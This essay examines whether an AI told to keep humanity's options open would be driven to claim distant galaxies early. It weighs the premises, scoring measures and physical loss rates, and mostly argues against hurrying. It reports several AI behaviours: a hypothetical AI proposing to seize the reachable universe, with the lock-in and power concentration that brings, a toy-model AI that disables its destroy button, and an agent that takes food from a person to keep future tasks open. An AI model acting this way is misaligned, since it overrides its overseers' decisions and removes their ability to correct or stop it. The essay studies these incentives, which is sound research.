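# Does keeping humanity's long-term options open require claiming cosmic resources early?

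## The argument that an AI preserving human options should expand into space

An option-preserving AI is a highly capable AI instructed to keep open the range of futures humanity could later choose. Writers on AI safety and the long-term future propose such instructions because humanity does not yet know what it wants and some decisions are irreversible. One question is whether such an instruction would oblige the AI to take possession of resources in space long before anyone had decided what to do with them.

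Suppose people build a superintelligent AI, one far more able than the best humans in every domain, and tell it to keep humanity's options open while they decide what they want. The AI proposes launching probes toward every reachable galaxy this decade. The probes would take control of the stars they found and wait for instructions. The AI reasons that humanity will have fewer resources left to choose how to use if it waits, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, and somebody else may get there first.

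### Why anyone would give an AI this instruction

The instruction to preserve human options assumes that we don't yet know which future is best. Writers since Plato have designed perfect societies that look dystopian to later readers. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, gives this as a reason not to commit to any utopia now. It recommends aiming for an intermediate state from which a society can steer toward a very good future, much as a teenager with no career in mind still benefits from an education. One condition it lists for such a state is that a wide variety of futures remain possible.

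The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted one version of this intermediate state, which they call the long reflection. In this proposed period, humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what it values before taking irreversible steps. Someone has to prevent catastrophes and keep humanity's options open during that time, and in the case above the AI is responsible for both.

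AI designers have their own reason to like the instruction, because machines cannot reliably work out what people want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, observe that human goals change and that behaviour is not enough to identify them, so they design an AI that forms no belief about anyone's actual goals. It uses a set of goals that a person might have, each defined as the set of world states in which that goal is met. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would attain it and discounts that probability for delay. It raises each result to a power greater than one (Heitzig and Potham favour squaring), which gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably. It then sums the results and takes the base-2 logarithm.

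The answer is the person's power, in bits. Someone who can achieve any one of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits, so doubling the number of achievable goals adds one bit. The AI tends to steer toward states in which people have more power over the long run, and it gives the most weight to the weakest people's power.

Heitzig and Potham don't mention space in this recipe, and their worked examples concern things such as menus, requests for confirmation and off switches. But they require that every possible state of the world fall under at least one possible goal. If the AI's model of the world contains distant galaxies, then states in which humans use those galaxies also fall under possible goals, and letting the galaxies move out of reach makes some of those goals unattainable.

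### What is out there, and how a probe would get to it

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilization starting from Earth could eventually use. In *Cosmic endowment*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2017) estimated it at about 4 × 10²⁰ stars, counting every star that probes from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries it over the horizon.

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) proposed the name "affectable universe" for the region that something leaving Earth now at light speed could ever reach. This region has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years and contains some 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those that astronomers can currently observe. A craft that maintains a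 fraction *f* of light speed can reach *f* times as far, and so *f*³ of the volume. At half the speed of light, it could reach an eighth of the galaxies.

Other estimates are lower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, gives about 10 billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars each. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives about 4 billion galaxies, which matches Yudkowsky's count if each has 100 billion stars. The estimates span a factor of five, but this makes little difference to the argument, because on any of them nearly everything that a civilization from Earth could ever use lies outside the Solar System.

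A fleet could not visit so many places one by one, so the proposal relies on self-replicating probes, uncrewed craft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination and send the copies on. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a problem profile from a careers-advice organisation, compares the process to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that drops many more acorns. Each probe needs only information and enough machinery to start growing, and the home civilization has to build only the first generation. The technical paper *Space races* describes an earlier model by the same researchers in which a civilization uses a small fraction of one solar system to send replicating probes to all reachable galaxies, then repeats the process to settle the stars inside each. The researchers meant the model to prove that settlement on this scale is physically feasible.

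Nobody has built such a probe. The AI's proposed timeline of "this decade" depends on advanced AI doing decades of engineering in a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defends that expectation at length.

The same technology is also alarming because a burst of launches might produce lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can change in practice once it is established. 80,000 Hours points out that the probes from one burst could settle most of the places anyone will ever settle, and that the decisions behind them could be difficult to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that star systems appear easier to defend than to attack, so the first arrivals could keep what they took, and the initial division of the stars would last indefinitely.

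This creates a dilemma for the option-preserving AI. People want such an AI largely because they fear lock-in, and sending probes everywhere is an unusually direct way to cause it. But losing the chance to reach a galaxy is also irreversible. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to ask for confirmation before an irreversible act, because acting at once would take away people's power to reverse their choice. Asking first helps when waiting keeps everything as it was, but in this case galaxies move permanently out of reach during the wait.

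### The six premises

To claim a resource, in what follows, is to get to it first and be able to keep others from taking it. The AI's case for launching then comes down to this:

1. Humanity's options include what it could do with resources beyond the Solar System.
2. Physical processes destroy these resources while humanity waits.
3. Rivals, from other worlds or from Earth, may take them.
4. Claiming them early stops the loss.
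5. Claiming them leaves their use undecided.
6. The control that this gives to the AI and its directors costs less than it saves.

Therefore an AI that preserves human options should claim these resources early.

Many people who write about the far future take premise 1 for granted. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes at least some of the reachable universe as "humanity's for the taking" because no other known intelligence is around to claim it. Forethought also lists material abundance among the things that might benefit a society whatever future it is aiming at, and stars contain vast material resources. A critic can answer that people have an option only if they can choose it, and that nobody can choose anything about a galaxy billions of light-years away.

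The physics behind premise 2 is mostly undisputed. Stars radiate energy that no one collects, a loss that philosophers call astronomical waste, and galaxies recede. But it is debatable whether the loss is large enough, relative to the endowment, to matter to an AI over any period that humanity might spend deliberating.

Premise 3 covers both the fear that an alien civilization is already spreading through space and the fear that a state, a company or another AI on Earth will launch while everyone else is still deliberating. The second fear motivates the suggestion that AIs gather resources on humanity's behalf while humans deliberate. Someone who rejects the premise must believe both that no aliens will arrive in time to matter and that rivals on Earth will either be unable to race for resources in space or agree not to.

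Premise 4 is less obvious than it sounds, because a claim has to do different things to prevent different losses. To save a receding galaxy, a probe has to reach it while it still can. To save the fuel in a burning star, it also has to stop the burning or store the energy, which is much harder. To keep a rival out, it has to defend what it has claimed. Expansion also uses up resources. *Space races* cites an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that competition would push an expanding species to spend more and more of what it finds on further settlement, "burning the cosmic commons". A critic can therefore deny that the claims would hold, or that much would remain afterward.

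Premise 5 moves the argument from physics to politics. The AI proposes to hold the galaxies in reserve, claiming them but leaving their final use undecided. But somebody has to write the probes' instructions, which specify whom they obey, what they build on arrival, and how they treat a rival or a living planet. 80,000 Hours quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky as saying that whoever runs the expansion might determine, for billions of years, who is in charge of the settlements and what values they have. A critic of premise 5 says that these instructions already decide most of what matters, and may add that any later message has to cross the same expanding space as the probes did.

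Premise 6 compares the options that early claims save with the options that everybody else loses when one AI, and the few people who direct it, hold most of the reachable universe. Those losses occur even if the AI and its directors have good intentions. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI, while making people more powerful, might inadvertently gain more power for itself than for them, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. In their toy model of an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, the AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would otherwise lose its help for good. A critic can therefore argue that the proposal would take more options from humanity than it would save.

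Another objection to premise 6 is that the people who eventually make the choice may choose badly. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the value of leaving decisions about space to later generations, points out that these decisions could fall to indifferent or malicious agents. Options the AI saved for them would be worth little and might do great harm.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

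The conclusion needs premises 1, 4, 5 and 6, together with either 2 or 3. If distant galaxies are not among humanity's options, losing them takes away nothing the AI was meant to protect. If early claims do not stop the loss, launching has drawbacks and no benefit. If claiming a galaxy settles how people will use it, the AI has made the choice it was meant to leave to them. If the control that comes with the claims destroys more options than the claims save, an AI meant to preserve options should not expand into space.

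Either the physical loss from burning stars and receding galaxies or the risk of losing resources to rivals would be enough to give the AI a reason to expand early. A critic who shows that the physical loss is negligible therefore hasn't answered the argument, because a defender can still point to rivals. The argument would be completely answered by showing that no one can claim a galaxy without deciding its use.

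Falling back on the threat of rivals alone makes the argument harder to defend. The AI's claims to stars must then hold against an opponent who wants them too, and arriving early does not guarantee that. The comparison in premise 6 also changes, because premises 2 and 3 determine how much expansion would save. The slower the physical loss and the less likely the rivals, the less control over everyone else the AI can justify.

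The six premises support claiming cosmic resources early, but someone could accept all six and still think it absurd to launch this decade. The right launch date depends on how quickly the resources disappear, how close the nearest rival is, and how much humanity would learn by thinking a little longer.

Premise 6 also has to hold when launching is compared with options other than doing nothing. If another arrangement would keep the same resources open while giving the AI less control, early claims have unnecessary downsides. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends delaying space settlement and restricting grabs for resources beyond Earth, in a section titled "Keeping our options open". This is nearly the opposite of what the AI proposes.

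## What counts as an option, and whether unclaimed galaxies are among humanity's options

Premise 1 is that humanity's options include what it could do with resources beyond the Solar System. A natural definition of an option is an outcome humanity could bring about if it chose to.

This makes an option different from a resource, which is material that some outcomes need. Galaxies outside the affectable universe aren't among anyone's options, however much matter they contain. An option also differs from a legal claim, since a treaty could assign an owner to every galaxy without changing what anyone can do there. Options include more than present abilities. A ten-year-old can't perform surgery today, but becoming a surgeon is one of her options, and closing every medical school would remove it.

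On this definition, a galaxy that no one can yet reach may already be an option, as long as some series of steps would end with humanity using it and people could take each step when the time came. Nobody today can choose anything about a galaxy billions of light-years away, as the critic says, but the same is true of the child and the surgery. The critic's objection to the word "humanity" is stronger. Eight billion people have never made a choice as a group, and a plan that needs their agreement, and then the patience of a great many generations, may be one they "could" carry out only in a weak sense.

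It therefore helps to treat having an option as a matter of degree. Heitzig and Potham do this in their formula for human power, where a goal adds to people's power if they have any chance of attaining it. That chance depends on the AI's predictions of human behavior and on its own future actions.

Small changes in the formula's discount for delay matter enormously at these distances. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. At a discount of 1 percent a year, a goal that far away keeps less than one part in 10^10,000 of its value. At 0.0001 percent a year, it keeps about 8 percent, or less than 1 percent after the squaring that Heitzig and Potham favour. But their AI also adds up the power that people will have at later dates, with a separate discount. If that second discount is mild enough, the AI has a reason to act now to put more galaxies within reach of people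 living millions of years from now.

So premise 1 is true in a weak sense, because some unclaimed galaxies are among humanity's options. But the launch proposal is justified only if those options matter a lot.

### Three ways to keep score

The simplest measure scores options in proportion to resources, so twice as many stars means twice the score. A logarithmic measure gives diminishing returns. Every doubling adds the same amount, so going from one star to two counts as much as going from half the endowment to all of it. A third measure counts humanity's options as intact as long as its resources stay above a threshold, which might be the 100 billion or so stars of a single galaxy.

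A common estimate is that a year's delay would lose humanity one part in five billion of the stars. If Yudkowsky's estimate of 4 × 10²⁰ stars is right, that is 80 billion stars, or most of a galaxy. Losing half would instead mean losing 2 × 10²⁰ stars.

| Measure | Full endowment | After losing one part in five billion | After losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 | 99.99999998 | 50 |
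| Logarithm of the number of stars | 68.4 bits | lower by 0.0000000003 bits | 67.4 bits |
| Threshold of one galaxy | enough | enough | enough |

An AI that uses the proportional measure never has enough, because the last star adds as much as the first. Of the measures, this one gives the strongest reason to take everything, but it doesn't give a reason to hurry. If launching this year instead of next year raises the chance of losing the whole endowment by more than one in five billion, the AI should wait. *Astronomical Waste*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this point. Bostrom holds that on moral theories that add value up linearly, the waste of cosmic resources outweighs everything else, but that the priority is to avoid missing out on space altogether, because that would lose far more than a year's delay.

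With the logarithm, losing half the universe lowers the score by one bit out of 68, or about 1.5 percent. The loss is one bit whether one counts stars or galaxies, though the percentage differs. A single galaxy of 100 billion stars scores 36.5 bits, more than half the maximum. More is still better, so an AI with no other concerns would take everything on this measure too if doing so had no drawbacks. But a fairly small drawback, such as a slightly higher risk of war, would be enough to make it stop long before that.

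The threshold measure gives the AI no reason to care about either loss. But an AI that is unsure how much is enough, or whether its one galaxy is safe, has a reason to claim more, because each additional galaxy reduces the risk of falling short. The designers would also have to specify how small a risk the AI should accept.

An AI built on Heitzig and Potham's formula could behave much like one that scores in proportion to resources, so it doesn't belong in the second row, even though the formula contains a logarithm. The logarithm is of the number of goals people can attain, which grows much faster than the number of stars. If people could put each of *N* galaxies to any of *m* uses, they would have *m*ᴺ possible combinations, and the logarithm of that is *N* × log₂ *m*, so each further galaxy adds the same number of bits. Heitzig and Potham require something like this through an axiom that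 a person's power over two worlds that don't interact is the sum of the person's power over each.

One remedy is to stop counting all outcomes equally. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a paper on how to stop AI agents from causing needless damage, measures options by which states of the world an agent can still reach. It notes that people often value some states much more than others, and suggests giving each state a weight. Most people would presumably give very little weight to the difference between two arrangements of a remote galaxy. But choosing the weights requires knowing what humanity values, and the reason for building an option-preserving AI was that humanity doesn't yet know this.

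### Losses that the AI does not cause

The proposal to launch also assumes that the AI should prevent losses that would happen without it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) examines this assumption on a much smaller scale. The researchers wanted an agent that completes its task without breaking things people might need later, so they gave it an extra reward for remaining able to do a range of possible future tasks. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses some of the reward.

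The reward gave the agent an unwanted incentive to take food away from a person who was eating, because no future task could involve the food once it was gone. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive, and they observed the behaviour in a simple simulated grid world. They note that irreversible actions by other agents can also provoke it. An AI that wants to seize stars before they burn out or before a rival arrives has much the same incentive.

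Krakovna and colleagues' solution was to compare the agent with a baseline, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent gets full reward for a future task if it is at least as able to do the task as it would have been under the baseline. The comparison excludes tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They proved that this method removes the interference incentive in deterministic environments, and it also removed the incentive in their grid world.

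Stars burn and galaxies recede if the AI does nothing, so an AI scored this way would have no reason to claim them. But the baseline has drawbacks. This part of the AI's reward would also give it no reason to stop an asteroid. And the result depends on what the default is, a question that Krakovna and colleagues leave open. In another of their examples, an agent opens a door to go out, and the wind then blows in and breaks a vase. They want the agent to close the door behind it, because the vase would have survived if the agent had never moved. Suppose the AI enforces a ban on launches while humanity deliberates. Without the AI, people might have gone to the stars, so the galaxies lost during the ban would count as losses the AI caused.

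The instruction to preserve options could therefore mean either "don't reduce our options" or "don't let our options shrink". Only the second clearly gives the AI a reason to expand.

### Whose options count

If only people now alive count, the endowment contains far more than they could personally use. Dividing 4 × 10²⁰ stars among eight billion people gives each person 50 billion, and it is hard to see how having only 25 billion would make anyone's life worse. On this view, something like the threshold measure seems right, and premise 1 gives little support to taking everything.

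There is an exception, because living people can have goals that aren't about their own lives. Someone may want the universe to contain as many happy beings as possible, and losing half the stars would set back that goal. Someone else may want the galaxies left as they are. An AI that takes both goals seriously can't treat launching as the neutral choice.

Counting all possible descendants makes the premise much stronger. Matter and energy limit how many descendants there can be, so every lost star means fewer possible lives, and the proportional measure becomes the natural one. But this requires saying that people who will never exist have options to lose. A possible person who never exists never makes a choice, and it is at least odd to say she was deprived of one.

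An intermediate position counts the descendants who will actually exist. They would have a real complaint if they needed resources that earlier generations had allowed to be lost. The strength of the premise then depends on how many descendants there will be, which humanity has yet to decide. An AI that settled the question by assuming the largest possible population would be making that decision for humanity.

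Heitzig and Potham's formula tends to weigh against the maximal view. When it combines different people's power at a given moment, adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged, and adding anyone less powerful lowers it. An AI scored this way therefore gains nothing at that step from making room for more people. Its priority is the power of the weakest people, and someone who can't get to a doctor gains more power from a clinic than from humanity claiming a second galaxy.

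### Wei Dai's question about astronomical waste

Even someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources might have a reason not to care much about the cosmic endowment. Wei Dai, a programmer who writes on decision theory and AI, raised this possibility in 2014 by asking whether the potential astronomical waste in our universe is too small to care about.

The argument starts from a time when people thought the universe might support unlimited computation. The best current guess is a finite amount, on the order of 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai imagines two people who don't yet know which is true. Tom wants as much total welfare as possible and hardly discounts the future, while Eve cares about herself and the near term. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, a million dollars, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom 100,000 dollars if it turns out to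 be vast. Tom accepts these lopsided terms because resources are worth much more to him in a vast universe.

Most people have some of Tom's values and some of Eve's. To handle such mixtures, Bostrom and Ord developed the idea of a moral parliament, in which each moral theory a person finds plausible gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Dai worried that the delegates would have struck the same deal as Tom and Eve. Since the universe looks small, the delegates who care about astronomical waste would have traded their votes away, so the person should now act as if the waste barely mattered. Dai reported still caring about it and asked whether that was a mistake.

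One commenter on the original post argued that a parliament able to make binding deals might as well settle on a single goal permanently, and that it would do better to make deals that respond to later discoveries. Another thought imaginary deals were unnecessary, because someone who learns that the universe is small can shift effort towards nearer concerns. A third doubted that people could keep the deal, since the sacrifices required in a vast universe might leave them unable to work productively.

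Dai returned to the subject in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) and accepted that someone with Tom's values may reject the argument. Dai also suggested that our decisions might influence much larger universes as well as our own, for instance if those universes contain simulations of ours. A commenter replied that preventing waste here would probably still make sense, because a civilization could later trade the resources or use them to investigate such possibilities.

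Philosophers have not taken the discussion much further. Replying to richard_ngo's (2019) question on an effective altruism forum, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called the problem "a central open problem in the moral parliament model" and found it strange that philosophers had done so little on it. John_Maxwell suggested giving all the delegates the same discount rate, or separating altruism from patience so that there are four kinds of delegate, but thought similar problems might recur in a form that doesn't involve discounting.

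The bargain never took place, and someone who doesn't feel bound by deals they would have made can reasonably ignore it. But an option-preserving AI still faces a difficulty, because scoring options in proportion to resources amounts to siding with Tom, and humanity was supposed to have time to decide how much weight Tom's values deserve.

### What it is worth to wait

Economists have studied a more ordinary version of the AI's problem, in which someone must decide whether to do something irreversible before knowing if it is a good idea. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers it for the natural environment, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who keeps a forest can still build the road later, but can't undo cutting the forest down. Henry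 proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

The averages leave out quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn more before committing. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines it as the value of postponing when one expects to learn, minus the value of postponing when one doesn't.

Suppose that expanding into space now is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Its average value is 1, so it is better than never expanding, which is worth 0. But suppose humanity can also wait, learn which value is correct, and expand only if it is +10. Let *d* be the share of the value lost through the delay. Half the time humanity expands and gets 10 × (1 − *d*), and half the time it stays at home and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 5 × (1 − *d*) on average, which is more than 1 if *d* is less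 than 0.8.

In Traeger's terms, waiting without learning anything would be worth 1 − *d*, so the quasi-option value is the remaining 4 × (1 − *d*). Expanding now is better only if its expected value of 1 exceeds the sum of these values.

The figure of 0.8 depends on the payoffs. If expansion had a 99 percent chance of turning out well, expanding now would be worth 9.82 and waiting 9.9 × (1 − *d*), so waiting would be worse even if the delay lost only 1 percent of the value. The figure also assumes that waiting reveals the answer. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. In the original example, if waiting has only a probability *q* of revealing the answer, it wins when *q* is greater than *d* / (4 × (1 − *d*)). A delay that loses half the value therefore needs a better than one-in-four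 chance of an answer, while one that loses one part in five billion needs a chance of about one in twenty billion.

Because *d* is a share of value, it also depends on how the AI scores options. With the proportional measure, a *d* of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the stars are gone. If the payoffs instead shrink with the logarithmic score, *d* reaches 0.8 only when about 13,000 of the 4 × 10²⁰ stars are left.

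This reasoning treats expansion as irreversible and waiting as safe. That is nearly right for the forest, because the land will still be there next year. Climate policy is harder, according to the OECD chapter, because governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions or undo the warming that happens while they wait for better information. The AI's choice resembles the climate case, since launching and waiting are both partly irreversible. Using quasi-option value to settle such a choice requires an estimate of how large each irreversible loss would be.

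*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually but sometimes means missing the chance altogether. Stars burning down are a gradual loss, so *d* rises slowly with each year of waiting. If a rival takes a galaxy and keeps it, *d* for that galaxy jumps to 1, and humanity can't apply anything it learns later there.

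## How much is lost by waiting if no one else is out there

Premise 2 is that physical processes destroy cosmic resources while humanity waits. How much reason this gives an AI to hurry depends on the yearly loss rate, the fraction of the cosmic endowment lost for each year of delay. The previous section used a rate of one part in five billion. This loss sounds negligible as a fraction but catastrophic when counted in lives or galaxies.

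### Bostrom's count of lost lives

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many people could be living on the resources humanity leaves unused. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it has about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around each star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that simulated people count, Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans. If an average star can support ten billion of them, each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

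These figures count the lives that people could have lived during the delay. But if a later civilization can still use the same matter, the delay only postpones most of those lives. Humanity permanently loses only the resources that decay or move out of reach in the meantime, which is a much smaller loss.

Bostrom concludes that safety outranks speed because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone today could cause or prevent last for years or decades. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million years.

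He allowed one exception. Someone who cares only about people now alive has more reason to want fast technological progress, because those people will otherwise die before they can benefit from it. But they most urgently need medicine that keeps them alive, and an AI could work on that without launching anything into space.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes Bostrom's further claim that reducing existential risk should come before everything else, arguing that many other projects have comparable expected value. That doesn't restore the case for hurrying, which depends on delay itself causing a large loss.

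### Galaxies that move out of reach

The affectable universe's radius of 16.5 billion light-years is shrinking by about one light-year a year, as Ord calculates. Light that leaves Earth next year will have missed a year of travel, and it never makes up the distance. (Ord measures distances on a grid that stretches with space, so that distant galaxies keep roughly the same positions on it.)

The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so a small fractional change in the radius changes the volume by three times as much:

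yearly volume loss ≈ 3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) = 1 / 5.5 billion

Galaxies are spread fairly evenly at this scale, so humanity loses the same fraction of the galaxies as of the space. Ord calculates that the region contains 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion, so the yearly loss is three or four galaxies. His published figures, "about one part in 5 billion" and 3 galaxies, agree with this after rounding. Many galaxies are small, so those lost each year may together hold fewer stars than the Milky Way.

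Slower probes lose the same fraction, because a year of delay shortens their reach by proportionally less.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

The first two rows follow from the yearly rate, and the rest come from Ord. After about 150 billion years, humanity could reach only the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

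A galaxy leaves the affectable universe when it becomes too late to set out for it. The galaxies that humanity loses first are the ones it would have had to wait longest to use. On Ord's figures, a probe that left today at light speed for one of the galaxies due to drop out this year would take some 400 billion years or more to arrive. At that speed, 99 percent of reachable galaxies are less than 100 billion years away.

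### Fuel that stars burn

The loss from burning stars depends on what a later civilization could use as fuel. Ord estimates that the stars in the affectable universe together emit 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or about 1.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules a year. He also estimates that starlight will carry off less than 0.001 percent of the region's total mass, which caps the energy of all future starlight at about 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules. If starlight were the only energy a later civilization could use, a year of burning would use up about one part in 25 billion of it, or somewhat more if the true total is well below the cap.

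Stars vary widely around this average. The brightest last about ten million years, so they burn a ten-millionth of their fuel each year. The Sun lasts about ten billion years, and the smallest red dwarfs last for trillions.

A year's delay in launching a probe loses the light that a galaxy's stars emit in the year after the probe would have arrived. Launching early can't save most of the bright stars shining now, because in any galaxy more than ten million light-years away they will have burned out before a probe arrives. Even at light speed, half of the reachable galaxies are more than 30 billion years away. By the time a probe reaches those, every Sun-like star shining today will have died, and slow-burning red dwarfs will make up more of what is left.

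The loss from waiting also depends on whether matter is still valuable after stars have fused it. The Sun turns about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen into helium every second, or one part in 70 billion of its hydrogen each year. But this fusion releases only 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's mass as energy, and the rest remains as helium.

In *To reduce astronomical waste* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues against hurrying because most of a star's energy is in its mass, so the light shining on empty planets barely reduces the total. He suggests dropping matter slowly into small black holes and collecting the radiation that physicists expect them to emit. Ord mentions a different method, in which matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light. Either method would work as well with helium as with hydrogen. If mass is the measure of usable energy, the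 Sun loses about one part in 15 trillion of it a year by shining.

Nobody has built such an engine, and Ord acknowledges the engineering obstacles. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the engine. If starlight is all anyone can ever use, the burning of stars adds about one part in 25 billion a year to the loss from expansion, for a total of about one part in 4.5 billion. If a civilization can use the stars' mass, burning adds almost nothing.

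### An estimate from the age of the universe

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar number in 2013 using much less astronomy. According to the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, he argued that because the universe has existed for about 10 billion years, we shouldn't expect cosmological processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value per year. A process that had destroyed one part in a million every year since the beginning would have left almost nothing by now.

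This is a rule of thumb, and Ord's rate is nearly double it. It works best for processes that have run throughout cosmic history, but the expansion of space began to accelerate only about 7.5 billion years after the Big Bang. An even newer process, such as an alien civilization spreading between galaxies, could take resources much faster. The rule is still a reassuring check on the physics, because Ord's cosmology would have to be very wrong for the loss over a few centuries to matter.

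The EA Forum entry uses Christiano's rate to make a comparison like Bostrom's. A decade of delay loses about a billionth of what humanity could attain. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe in the same decade loses a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much.

### Launching sooner or flying faster

Armstrong's main argument sets risk aside. Even if expansion were perfectly safe, he says, it would be worth waiting for faster probes.

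Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy. Stopping the probes is harder than launching them, because each has to carry the fuel it needs to slow down. Armstrong estimates that fission rockets could brake from about 50 percent of light speed, fusion rockets from 80 percent, and antimatter rockets from 99 percent.

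Because reach is proportional to speed, a probe that flies 1 percent faster gets 1 percent farther. Near light speed, that is about 165 million light-years, the same gain as launching some 165 million years sooner. It increases the reachable volume by 3 percent, which adds about 600 million galaxies. The extra speed adds distance throughout a journey of billions of years, whereas an earlier launch adds only the distance covered during the head start. Armstrong says that waiting a million years for an extra 0.1 percent of speed would be worthwhile. This is a cautious figure, since by the same arithmetic the gain and loss would be equal after a wait of 16 million years.

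Switching from fission-powered to fusion-powered probes would multiply the reachable volume by about four. Humanity could wait roughly 8 billion years for that improvement and still reach as many galaxies as it would by launching the slower fission probes today.

Armstrong makes an exception for the nearest galaxies. Andromeda is so close that flying 1 percent faster shortens the trip by only about 25,000 years, so waiting longer than that for the extra speed would mean arriving later. Several commenters on his post objected that nearby settlements would provide resources for research into better engines, which is a reason to send some slow probes early.

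Another commenter noted that launching a slow fleet doesn't prevent anyone from launching a fast one later. This is correct, and it limits what Armstrong's argument can prove. Suppose one fleet leaves now at 95 percent of light speed and another leaves a million years later at 99 percent. The first stays ahead for about 24 million light-years, so it arrives first in about three billionths of the reachable volume. Launching early therefore achieves very little, but it isn't wasteful in itself if probes take few resources. Any objection to launching early has to be about what the probes do when they arrive.

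The argument also does not support waiting forever. A probe already travelling at 99 percent of light speed can get only about 1 percent faster, and an AI that can do decades of engineering in a few years might get close to the best possible design fairly soon.

### Whole galaxies and small fractions

Some people find the loss appalling however small the fraction. In 2025, members of an online forum argued about whether a future civilization should dismantle the Sun for its energy when some people might want to keep it. One participant found both dismantling the Sun and leaving it alone horrifying. A two-year delay would lose only 0.00000004 percent of the universe, but the participant put this at 200 galaxies and 80 trillion stars, far more than anyone has ever thrown away.

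The percentage matches Ord's rate, but the number of galaxies is too high. The affectable universe has about 20 billion galaxies, and 0.00000004 percent of them is eight. Getting 200 requires starting from the hundreds of billions of galaxies in the observable universe, most of which are already out of reach. The objection still holds, because eight galaxies are an enormous amount to lose.

Another participant replied with an analogy to a health policy that would help the same tiny fraction of the world's population, about three people, but that only a dictatorial world government could impose. Hardly anyone would support such a policy, the participant argued, even though three lives matter. The first participant thought the comparison unfair, since the stars could hold more value than has ever existed, but agreed that good global coordination was far more important than getting them.

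The sceptic also estimated the loss from delay. If everyone alive received an equal share of the reachable universe, 160 people could make up for a year's delay by each giving up a tenth of their share. That estimate assumed a faster loss than Ord's, partly to allow for alien rivals. If the expansion of the universe is the only cause of loss, a year's delay loses about one and a half people's shares, which 15 people could make up for by each giving up a tenth of theirs.

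I̶n̶ practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

Both accept that the loss is real, but its importance depends on what it is compared with. If waiting improves anything that applies to the whole endowment, such as the chance of surviving to use it or the quality of what people do with it, the fraction lost is the right measure. Ord (2020) takes this view in *The Precipice*. The absolute number matters when the downside of launching early is fixed, regardless of the endowment's size. If launching were free, safe and reversible, the three galaxies lost each year by waiting would be an excellent reason to launch.

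An AI therefore has a reason to launch now if waiting brings no benefit, but almost any benefit from waiting outweighs that reason. In the earlier example, expansion is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Waiting 10,000 years is then better than expanding now if it has more than about a one in two million chance of revealing which value is correct.

### If dark energy is changing

All of these rates assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant, but recent observations have cast doubt on that. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) traces the original evidence for change to the combination of a map of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a catalogue of exploding stars, and the afterglow of the Big Bang. The evidence reached 4.2 sigma. Physicists usually want 5 sigma, which chance would produce less than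 once in a million tries.

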